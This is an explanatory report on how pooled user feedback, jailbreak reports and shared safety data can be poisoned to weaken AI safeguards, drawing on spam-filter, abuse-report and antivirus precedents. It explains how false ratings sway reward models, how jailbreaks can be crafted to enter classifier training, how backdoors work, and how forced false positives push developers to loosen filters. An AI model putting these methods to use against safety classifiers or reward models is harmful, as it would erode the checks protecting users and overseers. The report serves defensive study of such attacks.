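# Poisoning risks when AI safety relies on pooled user feedback and shared signals

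## What are pooled safety signals, and how can they be poisoned?

A pooled signal is data from many contributors that an organisation combines to train, adjust or check a safeguard. AI developers draw on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of chatbot answers, security researchers' reports of ways round filters, collections of dangerous prompts published by volunteers and companies, and other developers' warnings about attacks. Poisoning means contributing false or crafted data to make a system that learns from it behave as the attacker wants. The problem is older than chatbots. Spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail.

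Developers accept the risk of poisoning because no single organisation sees every attack. In June 2026 Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with what it called its strongest safeguards so far, and researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, an input written to make an AI model do what its safeguards forbid. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Weaker models could do the same in Anthropic's tests, so the practical danger was small. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to collect more such findings. A dishonest report could also lead to changes in a developer's safeguards if it passed the developer's checks.

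### What the contributions train

Models learn some safeguards in training, such as declining to explain how to build a weapon. Developers instil these partly through preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rated higher and away from those they rated lower. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses using several reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

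People cannot rate every response that a training run produces. Developers therefore use a reward model: a model trained on human ratings to score answers, whose scores then guide training. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used a standard formula for the AI characters in Meta's chat apps. For a conversation x and two candidate answers a and b, the reward model r gives each answer a number, and the predicted probability that a person prefers a is

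P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points gives the higher-scoring answer about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices, and each adjustment is proportional to how surprising the choice was. If the better answer already leads by two points, an honest vote for it moves the scores with a strength of 0.12, and a false vote against it with 0.88, about seven times as much. Honest votes still prevail where they are plentiful, because the scores settle where the predicted probability matches the actual split. On a subject that hardly anyone rates, a handful of false votes may make up most of the votes. This follows from the formula alone. Large models carry lessons over from one subject to another, so only experiments can show how far this holds for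 them.

Other safeguards sit outside the model, such as safety classifiers, which are separate models that label an AI system's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic by reading the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. A classifier can wrongly block harmless content (a false positive) or wrongly let harmful content through (a false negative).

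Developers correct such errors by retraining. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, developed new training data from those rules, retrained the biology classifier and verified that it still generally triggered on dangerous material. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may also use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, so a user can contribute to a filter by triggering it.

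### One contribution from start to finish

Nie and colleagues document the whole chain in a working product, across 15 model versions between January 2024 and April 2025. When a user chatting with an AI character on Instagram gives an answer a thumbs-up, Meta logs the conversation, the reaction, any written comment, and whether the user continued chatting within ten minutes. An outsider has the most influence at this stage, because users write half of the conversation, steer the other half and choose the reaction.

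Filtering comes next. Automated checks remove private and unsafe material, and a clustering step discards prompts that closely resemble one another. Meta also holds the sample to certain proportions: no single character may account for more than 3% of the conversations, and at least 10% must be opening turns. An attacker who pasted the same text a thousand times would probably lose most of it at this stage. One who varied the wording and spread the work over many characters would fare better, because none of the main constraints that the paper lists counts contributions per account. (That is an inference from the design. Meta reports no such attack.)

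Trained annotators then answer questions about the responses, rank alternatives and rewrite poor ones. The outsider no longer controls the label but still supplied the text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term "clean-label poisoning" for attacks that work without control of the labels, so outsiders can still poison the data when the labeller is trustworthy.

When Meta combined the sources, it relied mainly on the annotators' preferences because it considered user signals noisy even after extensive filtering. The team experimented with five user signals (continuing the chat, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback) but used models of only two, continuing and thumbs-up, to help select training examples. Our user's thumbs-up therefore affects the next model indirectly, through the examples it helps select.

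Users can also influence a model at the testing stage. Meta keeps its test and training conversations separate, but it samples many of the test conversations from the same user traffic. A candidate model that does well goes into an A/B test, a live comparison that typically sends 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one for a week. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in its A/B tests, and it also used this data as a training signal in an April 2025 update. False ratings could therefore affect both a model's training and its evaluation.

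The usual safeguard against this is a golden set, a curated test set that outside contributors can't change and that a new version must pass before release. Meta's twelfth version shows why it helps to test on prompts from outside public traffic, although its problem came from over-training, not an attack. The reward model rated the new version's answers higher on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In live use, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a wide gap between results on user and internal prompts as a warning.

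Before deployment, a Meta model must pass automated evaluation and a review by red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The full cycle took Meta weeks or months, but it can be far shorter. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes turning user interactions with the company's coding model into reward signals and producing a new version every five hours. Such a short cycle leaves people little time to notice anything odd in the data.

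### The four channels

Contributions reach safeguards by four main routes, which differ in how easily a stranger can get in.

| Channel | Who can contribute | Who checks | What the data changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of answers | Any user | Mostly automated filters, sometimes annotators | The reward model, and through it the model's answers and refusals |
| Reported jailbreaks | Security researchers, firms that watch public forums, users whose chats a filter flags | The developer's safety staff or an automated pipeline | The safety classifier |
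| Public or purchased safety datasets | Crowdworkers, volunteers, data vendors | The publisher, then the developer who adopts the data | Training and test data for models and classifiers |
| Exchanges between organisations | Companies, government bodies, research partners | The sender, then the recipient | What the recipient blocks, tests for and investigates |

Ratings are the easiest signal to contribute. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* notes that people who have opted out of training can still send feedback, and that the feedback covers the entire conversation. The obvious abuse is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many independent contributors. Detecting one requires provenance, a record of where a contribution came from and who vouched for it, which can conflict with privacy. Anthropic removes the link between a rating and the user's identity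 before using the rating, which protects the user but means that any check for a crowd of fake accounts has to happen first.

Because few people rate anything, each rating can carry a lot of weight. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users of Meta's assistant leave on its answers. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the team raised the share to 10% in a dataset of one million examples. That dataset held 100,000 hearts, where a plain sample would have held about 1,000. If an attacker got 1,000 false hearts into it, the poisoning rate (the share of the training data that the attacker supplied) would be 0.1% of all examples but 1% of the hearts. A poisoning rate therefore means little without the total it is measured against. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally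 adversarial" but left the adversarial examples in, relying on a separate safety reward model built from expert annotations to offset them.

Reported jailbreaks come from a smaller and more skilled group. Anthropic pays substantial rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks, which defeat a filter across a whole class of harmful requests. It also hires outside firms to monitor public forums and black markets for signs of others. If the company trains on what these firms find, an attacker might be able to poison the training data by posting in a monitored forum, without submitting anything to the company.

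Contributors to a dataset may be several steps removed from the developer. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that organisations typically depend on crowdsourcing or open-source communities for examples of how a model should follow or refuse instructions, and that attackers can mix in their own samples because this data is hard to vet. Another survey, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), lists benchmark construction among the points where poison can enter, so poisoned data may also compromise the tests meant to detect it.

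Exchanges between organisations have the fewest contributors. Some run through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and others go directly to governments. After the Fable 5 episode, for example, Anthropic promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response. A false entry would be harder to plant in these exchanges, but one that got in would carry the credibility of the organisation that passed it on.

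### Poisoning and evasion

Most jailbreaks are evasion attacks, in which the attacker finds an input that the safeguard fails to catch. The safeguard doesn't change, and the next attempt needs another such input. Poisoning changes the safeguard for every user until the developer notices and retrains it or restores an older version.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses a game to explain the difference between evasion and poisoning. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H and trains it on a dataset D to produce a filter f = H(D), which then classifies new inputs. In evasion, a type of "exploratory" attack, the attacker manipulates only the new inputs, and f stays fixed. In poisoning, which the paper calls a "causative" attack, the attacker contaminates D, which changes f. The paper also grades attacks by breadth, from a single message that the attacker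 wants misjudged to any message.

The Amazon jailbreak was evasion by this definition, but an evasion can also become poisoning if the developer learns from it. *Rapid Poison* (2026) points out that safety classifiers must keep adapting as new jailbreaks appear, and some systems do so automatically. An input that fools the classifier f today may therefore end up in the training data D for the next version of f, and an attacker can write it with that in mind.

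A backdoor combines the two. It is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. The attacker uses the training data to make the model link the cue to the behaviour, then supplies the cue when the model is in use. This is why NIST singles out backdoors as the attacks that need control of both training and test inputs. For a public chatbot that is a modest requirement, since the same person can rate answers and later type prompts. Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because they do not contain the cue.

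### Why an attacker might want a filter to block more

An attacker's obvious aim is to cause false negatives, so that the filter lets through spam or dangerous instructions. Even honest ratings can favour permissiveness. Han and colleagues found that their heart-based reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals because users seldom reward them. Screening the data with a light safety classifier barely helped.

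An attacker may also aim for false positives. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this in experiments on a spam filter, explaining that a user who keeps losing legitimate mail "is likely to disable the filter" and will then see the spam. A dishonest business might also want a competitor's mail blocked. For AI safeguards, the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. *Rapid Poison* reports attacks that made a safety classifier block harmless queries in a chosen format, on a chosen subject or about a chosen company.

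There is good evidence that over-blocking hurts developers commercially, which gives them a reason to loosen their filters, though none of these cases involved poisoning. An earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) states that these figures limited how practical the system was to deploy. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and in August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter, cutting the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

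Anthropic had planned that narrowing from the start, knew why the filter was too broad, and redrew its rules case by case. A developer with a poisoned filter would see the same complaints without knowing their cause. Judging from how classifiers work, the likely danger is that a quick fix would also let harmful requests through. Many classifiers give each request a score and block those above a threshold. If poisoning has pushed up the scores of harmless requests, raising the threshold restores service, but harmful requests with middling scores then pass as well. The attacker gets these false negatives without having to train the filter to accept harmful requests.

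## How have attackers poisoned spam filters and abuse reports?

Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter by reporting spam as "not spam". If the filter had learned from those reports, it would have let similar messages through. Google's Bursztein (2018) disclosed the attempts in *Attacks against machine learning* and wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly use this tactic.

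The attack needs no special access, since anyone with a Gmail account can report a message as "not spam". Spammers' repeated attempts are good evidence that they thought the method worthwhile, but Bursztein doesn't disclose how many reports they sent, how many accounts they used or whether more spam reached inboxes as a result. Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so misleading one component may have had little effect. Bursztein recommends countermeasures, such as capping each user's share of the training data, but doesn't say which ones Gmail had in place.

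Hotmail had faced the same method years earlier, according to a lawsuit Microsoft filed in June 2010. Microsoft (2010) alleged that Boris Mizhen and others had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. If so, this was a Sybil attack that used human labour, and a check for automated clicking would probably have missed it. The trade publication Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that an associate of Mizhen's cited the votes in his defence, arguing that the messages couldn't be spam because so many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox.

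Other spammers voted from stolen accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider and found bots using compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes interfered with the filter, so the computers sending the spam could continue for longer. Existing detection methods did not catch these accounts. The team's method, which looked for clusters of accounts, flagged 1.1 million as potentially compromised, with a false-alarm rate of 0.17%. A rule that distrusts new accounts wouldn't exclude stolen ones, because they belong to real people and have ordinary histories.

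### Poisoning a filter with honestly labelled spam

All these spammers lied about what their messages were. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in laboratory experiments that an attacker could ruin a filter without any false labels (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*). They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, and assumed that an organisation retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its users receive. The attacker can send mail to those users and choose the text, but has little control over the headers, and the organisation correctly labels all of this mail as spam. The attacker wants to cause so many false positives that users switch the filter off.

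SpamBayes starts by giving each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). For a word w, the raw score is

P(w) = (share of spam containing w) / (share of spam containing w + share of legitimate mail containing w).

A word that has appeared in only one message, a spam, would get a raw score of 1, which is far too confident. SpamBayes therefore mixes the raw score with a neutral starting assumption:

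f(w) = (s × x + n × P(w)) / (s + n),

where n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score assumed for an unknown word, and s is the weight of that assumption. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, the 2003 article that proposed this formula, suggests starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5. The word seen once then scores 0.75.

To judge a whole message, the filter takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with a statistical test devised by R. A. Fisher, which multiplies the scores together and asks how surprising so small a product would be if the scores were random. Small scores dominate a product, so the test is good at noticing innocent words and poor at noticing spammy ones. SpamBayes gets round this by running it twice. The first run uses the scores f(w) and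 gives a number H, which is close to 0 if the message contains many strongly innocent words. The second uses 1 − f(w) and gives S, which is close to 0 if it contains many strongly spammy ones. The message's final score is

I = (1 + H − S) / 2.

Plain spam has H near 1 and S near 0, so I is near 1. A message with strong evidence on both sides, such as a friend's email that quotes a spam, scores near 0.5. By default, SpamBayes labels messages that score up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam and the rest as "unsure". Nelson and colleagues consider legitimate mail marked "unsure" nearly as bad as a false positive, because the user either has to search a second folder for it or gets no help from the filter.

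The weakness is in the first formula, which scores a word only by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. An attacker can therefore make an ordinary word suspect by putting it in enough spam. Suppose an engineering firm trains its filter on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "turbine" appears in 10 of the legitimate messages and in no spam. Its raw score is 0 and its adjusted score is 0.5 / 11, or about 0.05, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. Then 101 attack messages arrive, all containing "turbine", and the firm correctly files them as spam. The word now appears in 101 of 5,101 spam messages (1.98%) and still in 0.2% of legitimate ones. Its raw score rises to 1.98 / (1.98 + 0.2), or 0.91, and its adjusted score to 0.90, which is strong evidence that a message is spam.

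The same attack changes the scores of common words less. The score of a word that appears in 1,000 of the legitimate messages and 50 of the spam would rise only from 0.05 to 0.13. The attack does the most damage to words with little honest data, much as false votes have the most influence over a reward model on subjects that hardly anyone rates.

An attacker doesn't need to know which words a firm uses, because a message can contain a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues tested an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups, using a public collection of spam and legitimate mail based on emails from the energy company Enron. With 101 attack messages (about 1%) in a training set of 10,000, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less harm because it lacked the slang and misspellings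 that people use in real email.

That 1% understates the attacker's share of the text. At 204 attack messages, or 2% of the total, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, which is roughly 86% of all the words in the combined mail. A limit on message length might well have stopped the attack in this form. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to such checks, but they did not test this.

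### Blocking one message

The same study tested a narrower attack against a single message that the attacker expects the victim to receive. In its example, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client sends the client spam containing words the bid is likely to include, such as the names of the rival's products and staff.

Nelson and colleagues randomly chose 20 legitimate emails and, for each one, added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. (The paper gives this as 16% of the original messages, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) An attacker who guessed only 30% of the target email's words changed its classification in 60% of cases. Partial guesses work because the scores of the guessed words rise sharply, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

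The researchers proposed two defences. Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, tests each new message before the filter learns from it. It trains one small filter with the message and another without it, then compares their mistakes on correctly labelled mail. If the message makes the results clearly worse, RONI discards it. In the first trial, which used a test set of 50 messages, each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate emails the small filter recognised correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. Because of that gap, RONI caught every dictionary message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

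In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) repeated the test on a larger scale. RONI again caught every dictionary message, but it also threw out 2.8% of legitimate mail and 3.1% of ordinary spam. With no attack under way, a filter trained on what remained recognised 95% of legitimate mail, down from 97%, and 87% of spam, up from 80%, evidently because some of the removed messages had made it worse at detecting spam. Training with RONI took roughly a hundred times as long, although the researchers hadn't optimised the code. They also warned that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they differ from everything in the filter's training data, which would be a serious drawback for a safeguard that has to keep up with new attacks.

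RONI did poorly against the attack on one message. Barreno and colleagues measured how often the targeted email still counted as legitimate when attack messages made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target still classed as legitimate, no defence | Target still classed as legitimate, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
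| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Even when the attacker guessed every word of the target email, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages. It measures each message's effect on a sample of existing mail, but the target is a future email that may not resemble anything in that sample. Ordinary tests miss backdoors for much the same reason. A golden set would presumably miss these attacks too, unless it happened to contain something like the target.

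The other defence leaves the poisoned messages in the training data and moves the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so a different cut-off might still separate the two. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half the data and scored the other half. For each cut-off, they counted the mistakes it would cause, which are the spam scoring below it and the legitimate mail scoring above it. They set the lower threshold where missed spam made up 5% of those mistakes and the upper one where it made up 95%, or used 10% and 90% instead.

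With these thresholds, the filter never classed legitimate mail as spam, however strong the attack. But it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker had supplied only 1% of the messages, so users would have lost most of the benefit of having a filter.

### Did spammers ever do this?

Before any of these experiments, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) examined whether the threat was real. Bayesian filters, such as SpamBayes, judge mail by its word statistics. Graham-Cumming noticed that opinions about poisoning them followed commercial interest: companies selling other kinds of filter said that poisoning worked, while a company selling a Bayesian filter said that it had little effect. He therefore reviewed the published tests. He had a stake too, as a member of the project behind POPFile, another Bayesian filter.

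Many of the experiments he reviewed tested whether adding innocent words to spam helped it evade filters. Random words were useless, with only 0.04% of the padded messages getting through in his own earlier test. Carefully chosen words did better, especially if the spammer could find out which messages had arrived, but users could prevent spammers from finding out by blocking remote images. One of the experiments, by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, involved the kind of poisoning that Nelson and colleagues later studied. Adding common English words to spam used in training and testing reduced the share of blocked messages that really were spam from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

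Graham-Cumming then tried a new attack, which flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained one made-up word, to dilute the statistics so that every genuine spam word looked less suspicious. It barely worked. He needed 341,700 extra messages, about 34 times the number of real messages in the test, to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered. The attack also depended on a filter that retrained itself on its own classifications. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable", and he reported no case of a spammer succeeding with it.

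The SpamBayes study weakens the first half of that verdict, since 101 messages did far more damage than his 341,700. Part of the reason is that he was trying to get spam delivered, while the dictionary attack only has to get legitimate mail blocked. His doubts about whether spammers actually did such things have held up better. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the known attacks on working spam filters were mostly evasion, and their own evidence for dictionary attacks came entirely from the laboratory.

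The real campaigns against Hotmail, Gmail and the provider that Ramachandran and colleagues studied all relied on false votes, probably because spammers earn money when people see their messages. A false "not spam" vote directly helps those messages get seen, whereas a dictionary attack helps only if users give up on their filter. Someone who wants to silence a person or hurt a competitor has a better reason to cause false positives, and the clearest real cases come from abuse reports.

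### Reports against innocent targets

Bursztein calls this "feedback weaponization". In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to try to lower its ranking in Apple's and Google's app stores. He also found a black-market post about using Google to eliminate a competitor. A false report can do harm before any model trains on it, because a moderator or an automated rule may act on it directly. If the platform also trains a filter on past reports, the false report can poison the filter too.

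In December 2021 Meta announced that it had taken down a network in Vietnam that was trying to get critics of the government removed from Facebook. According to Gleicher in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, its members coordinated false complaints about activists and others, sending hundreds and sometimes thousands against a target. They needed only Facebook accounts and the ordinary reporting tools. Gleicher does not say how many of the targets lost their accounts. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government* reported that the Vietnamese government said the accounts Meta had removed belonged to "anti-state" elements.

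Most of the complaints came from authentic and duplicate accounts, so a search for fake accounts would have found only part of the network. If anything exposed the people using authentic accounts, it would have been their coordination. Meta found a similar network in Russia a few months later. According to Meta (2022), its members repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for fictitious violations.

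The Vietnamese network also faked evidence for its complaints. Engadget's *Facebook details its takedown of a mass-harassment network* described how the operators copied their targets' accounts and then reported the real ones as impersonators. Impersonation was among the most common complaints, according to Meta's full report, which is quoted in *Incident I00082*, an entry in a public catalogue of such operations. The report adds that the operators often changed the names and genders on their fake accounts to match a new target. A moderator who looked into such a complaint would have found two accounts in the same name. Checking which was older might not have shown which was real, since an old fake could take a new name.

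A report can therefore mislead in two ways. The reporter may lie about what happened or pose as many people, or the evidence may be false, in which case even an honest reporter can pass it on. The Vietnamese network used both methods, while an attack on the Tor network in autumn 2024 used only false evidence.

### Honest complaints about forged traffic

Tor is a network that hides its users' identities by passing their encrypted traffic through a chain of volunteers' servers, called relays. On 20 October 2024, people began to complain, wrongly, that the servers that maintain the list of relays were scanning other computers for open ports, which is often a prelude to a break-in. Similar complaints about ordinary relays followed. According to the Tor Project's own account, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), an attacker had sent the packets from elsewhere and forged the sender's address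 on each one so that it appeared to come from a Tor server.

Attackers can forge a sender's address because some internet providers don't check that outgoing packets carry a genuine one. A computer that receives a connection request replies to the address in the request, so the forger never sees the reply and can't complete the connection. A real scan needs those replies, but this attacker only needed someone to notice the request and complain about the forged address.

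Security systems automatically logged the attempts and sent complaints to the companies that hosted the relays, including OVH and Hetzner. In a message posted under *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, one operator said Hetzner had forwarded a complaint about only nine forged connection attempts. The attacker apparently wanted to get Tor's addresses onto blocklists, which are pooled signals that many networks use to decide whose traffic to refuse.

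The attack did little damage. A few relays went offline for a time, and Tor's users noticed nothing, although volunteers had to persuade hosting companies to restore their accounts. Investigators traced the source of the packets, and it was shut down on 7 November. Some operators doubted that the attack had ended. One replied to gus, reporting signs of forged traffic aimed at a relay that had started only after the announcement. The attacker's identity remained unknown, and SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* listed governments, activists and criminals among those who might benefit.

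Checking whether the reporters were genuine would not have stopped this attack, because they were real organisations accurately reporting packets they had received. A search for Sybil accounts would have found none, and agreement between reporters would have been misleading, because the attacker could send forged packets to all of them. Hosting companies needed to consider what the evidence could prove. A request to open a connection does not reliably identify its sender, but a completed connection is much harder to fake because the sender has to receive the reply. Hosts that ignored complaints based on requests alone would have rejected most of the complaints this campaign produced.

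Scoring reporters on how often they had been right could still have reduced the volume of complaints somewhat, because many came from one company, WatchdogCyberDefense, which seems to have been sincere but careless. In *A plea to ignore abuse reports from "watchdogcyberdefense.com"*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, a relay operator complained that the company made no attempt to filter out forged addresses, and asked hosting companies to send its reports to their spam folders until it understood the problem. The company later told SecurityWeek that it had started working on a way to identify forged addresses. But even a careful reporter would have been wrong if it trusted the sender's address. The same could happen to an honest firm that watches forums for jailbreaks, though this is an inference from the Tor case.

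False evidence can also make people stop trusting the reports a system sends them. One network operator who replied to the plea said that sellers on criminal forums had offered the same trick a couple of years earlier, using forged traffic to provoke complaints from Hetzner until the victim's provider cut the victim off. He had tried to explain the problem to Hetzner without success, and his company now discards every abuse report from Hetzner, including any that are true.

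## What happened when antivirus companies shared poisoned samples?

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began treating three harmless programs as malware: the installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a small file utility. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. A day earlier, someone had sent hundreds of crafted files into Microsoft's automated systems through a service that antivirus companies use to share suspicious files with their competitors. Because the files came through this kind of sharing, the incident is the closest precedent for rival AI developers exchanging safety data.

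### How files and verdicts travel

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a file and see which antivirus scanners flag it. Harley and Canto (2011), who worked for the antivirus company ESET and for VirusTotal, report in *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning* that it opened in 2004 with 11 scanners and had 43 by July 2011. By then it was sending antivirus companies tens of thousands of possibly infected files a day. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the site now uses over 70 scanners and blocklists, and the companies behind them receive the results and use them to improve their products. If a scanner seems to have missed a malicious file, its maker gets a copy.

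No company could examine all this by hand. Batchelder and Jia explain in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013) that Microsoft automated its response because malware arrived in large volumes and each piece circulated only briefly. The system collected files from customers and other companies, ran them, inspected their code and checked how competitors' scanners classified them. It used these results and each file's reputation to determine whether the file was malicious. If so, it generated a signature, a pattern that the antivirus program looks for, and sent it to customers. Each new signature could also add a flag on VirusTotal, giving the remaining companies more reason to write their own.

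Product tests added to the pressure, as the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab explained in Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. Magazines liked tests with hundreds of thousands of files, far more than a tester could check, so testers classified many files by who had supplied them and how many scanners flagged them. A company that correctly left a harmless file unflagged could lose marks because its competitors had flagged it.

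### How copying creates false agreement

A German computer magazine tested how much antivirus companies copied one another. It created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to flag it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file.

Kaspersky Lab repeated the experiment with more files and publicised the results in January 2010. It created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files that Kaspersky Lab had falsely flagged. The other ten were a sensible control, but Kaspersky Lab didn't say in its account whether anyone flagged them. It conceded that some of the detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, the rules of thumb scanners use to judge unfamiliar files.

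ESET, which had not flagged any of the files, was unimpressed. Its blog post *Kaspersky virus total and unacceptable shortcuts* (WeLiveSecurity, 2010) pointed out that several of the 14 had flagged only one or two files. At least two products also later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program. ESET wondered whether the fake detections had led a company to distrust that compiler's output in general. If so, the experiment had caused false positives on files nobody had planted.

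Better evidence of copying emerged by accident a few months later. Panda Security, another antivirus company, had released a harmless file that customers could use to check their connection to its servers. On 20 March 2010, Kaspersky Lab's scanner flagged the file as "Bredolab", an unrelated piece of malware. Over the next eight weeks, 22 more scanners began flagging it, 14 of them under some version of that name. Two even used the same variant code, "djl". Companies working separately might all have flagged an unusual file, but they would hardly have chosen the same wrong name. Kaspersky Lab, which had complained of being copied, made the original error this time and later withdrew the signature.

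Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky Lab, ran a similar test but never flagged the files itself. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at first, and a week later half of all the products did. Sharov was recalling an experiment from more than three years earlier and gave no names, but his account suggests that false agreement can start from ordinary scanner errors.

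Copying another company's verdict adds no evidence that a file is malicious. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 of the 100,000 files a company receives are malicious. A leading competitor's scanner flags 80% of the malicious files and 2% of the harmless ones, which makes 800 correct flags and 1,980 false positives. A flagged file therefore has a 29% chance of being malicious (800 / 2,780). If 14 other companies copy every verdict, each of those 2,780 files carries 15 flags, but its chance of being malicious is still 29%.

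By contrast, a single company that did its own analysis, with the same error rates as the leader but unrelated mistakes, would flag 640 of the 800 malicious files and about 40 of the 1,980 harmless ones. A file that both companies flagged would have a 94% chance of being malicious, so one independent check is much stronger evidence than 14 copies of the leader's verdict.

The general rule uses odds, here the number of malicious files for each harmless one:

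odds after the flags = odds before × (p₁ / q₁) × (p₂ / q₂) × …

For each company, p is the probability that it flags the file if the file is malicious, and q is the probability that it flags the file if the file is harmless, both given the flags already there. The leader's ratio, p/q, is 0.80 / 0.02, or 40. A pure copier flags whatever the leader flags, so its p and q are both 1. Its ratio is therefore also 1, and fourteen such copiers leave the combined ratio at 40.

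Real companies fall somewhere in between. If each of the 14 analysed one file in ten for itself and copied the leader on the rest, its ratio would be 0.98 / 0.902, or about 1.09. All 14 flags would then raise the chance from 29% to 56%, still well short of what one independent company achieves. An attacker can weaken the evidence further by choosing a harmless file that the leader is sure to flag. The leader's q then rises towards 1, and even the first flag provides almost no evidence.

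Counting flags is still common. According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), most research papers that use VirusTotal call a file malicious once a set number of companies have flagged it. *MH-1M* (2025), which presents a dataset of Android apps, treats one or two flags as a possible false positive and eight or more as a much stronger sign of malware. The 15 flags in the example are well above that threshold.

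Some of the duplication is easy to correct because companies openly license one another's technology. *MalDICT* (2023) identified 11 products in its data that relied at least partly on the BitDefender engine. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool for identifying malware families, counts matching labels from related products as a single vote. But it can only do this for known relationships, and according to both papers, other causes of agreement are poorly understood.

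Copying competitors' verdicts can also save work. In a comment on the KrebsOnSecurity article, Kurt Wismer argued that collaboration means dividing the labour, and that companies which recheck every competitor's verdict are duplicating it. But a company can rely on a competitor's analysis without counting each repetition of it as new evidence.

### Two waves of crafted files

The attacks on Microsoft exploited this trust. In the first wave, from 6 March to 12 April 2013, an unknown attacker uploaded about 300 files to VirusTotal through Tor. Each was a clean file with fragments of known malware signatures added. Microsoft's system classified the files as disguised malware and generated a "proactive" signature, a broad kind meant to catch unseen versions. The signature matched the clean part of the file, so it also matched the genuine program on customers' computers.

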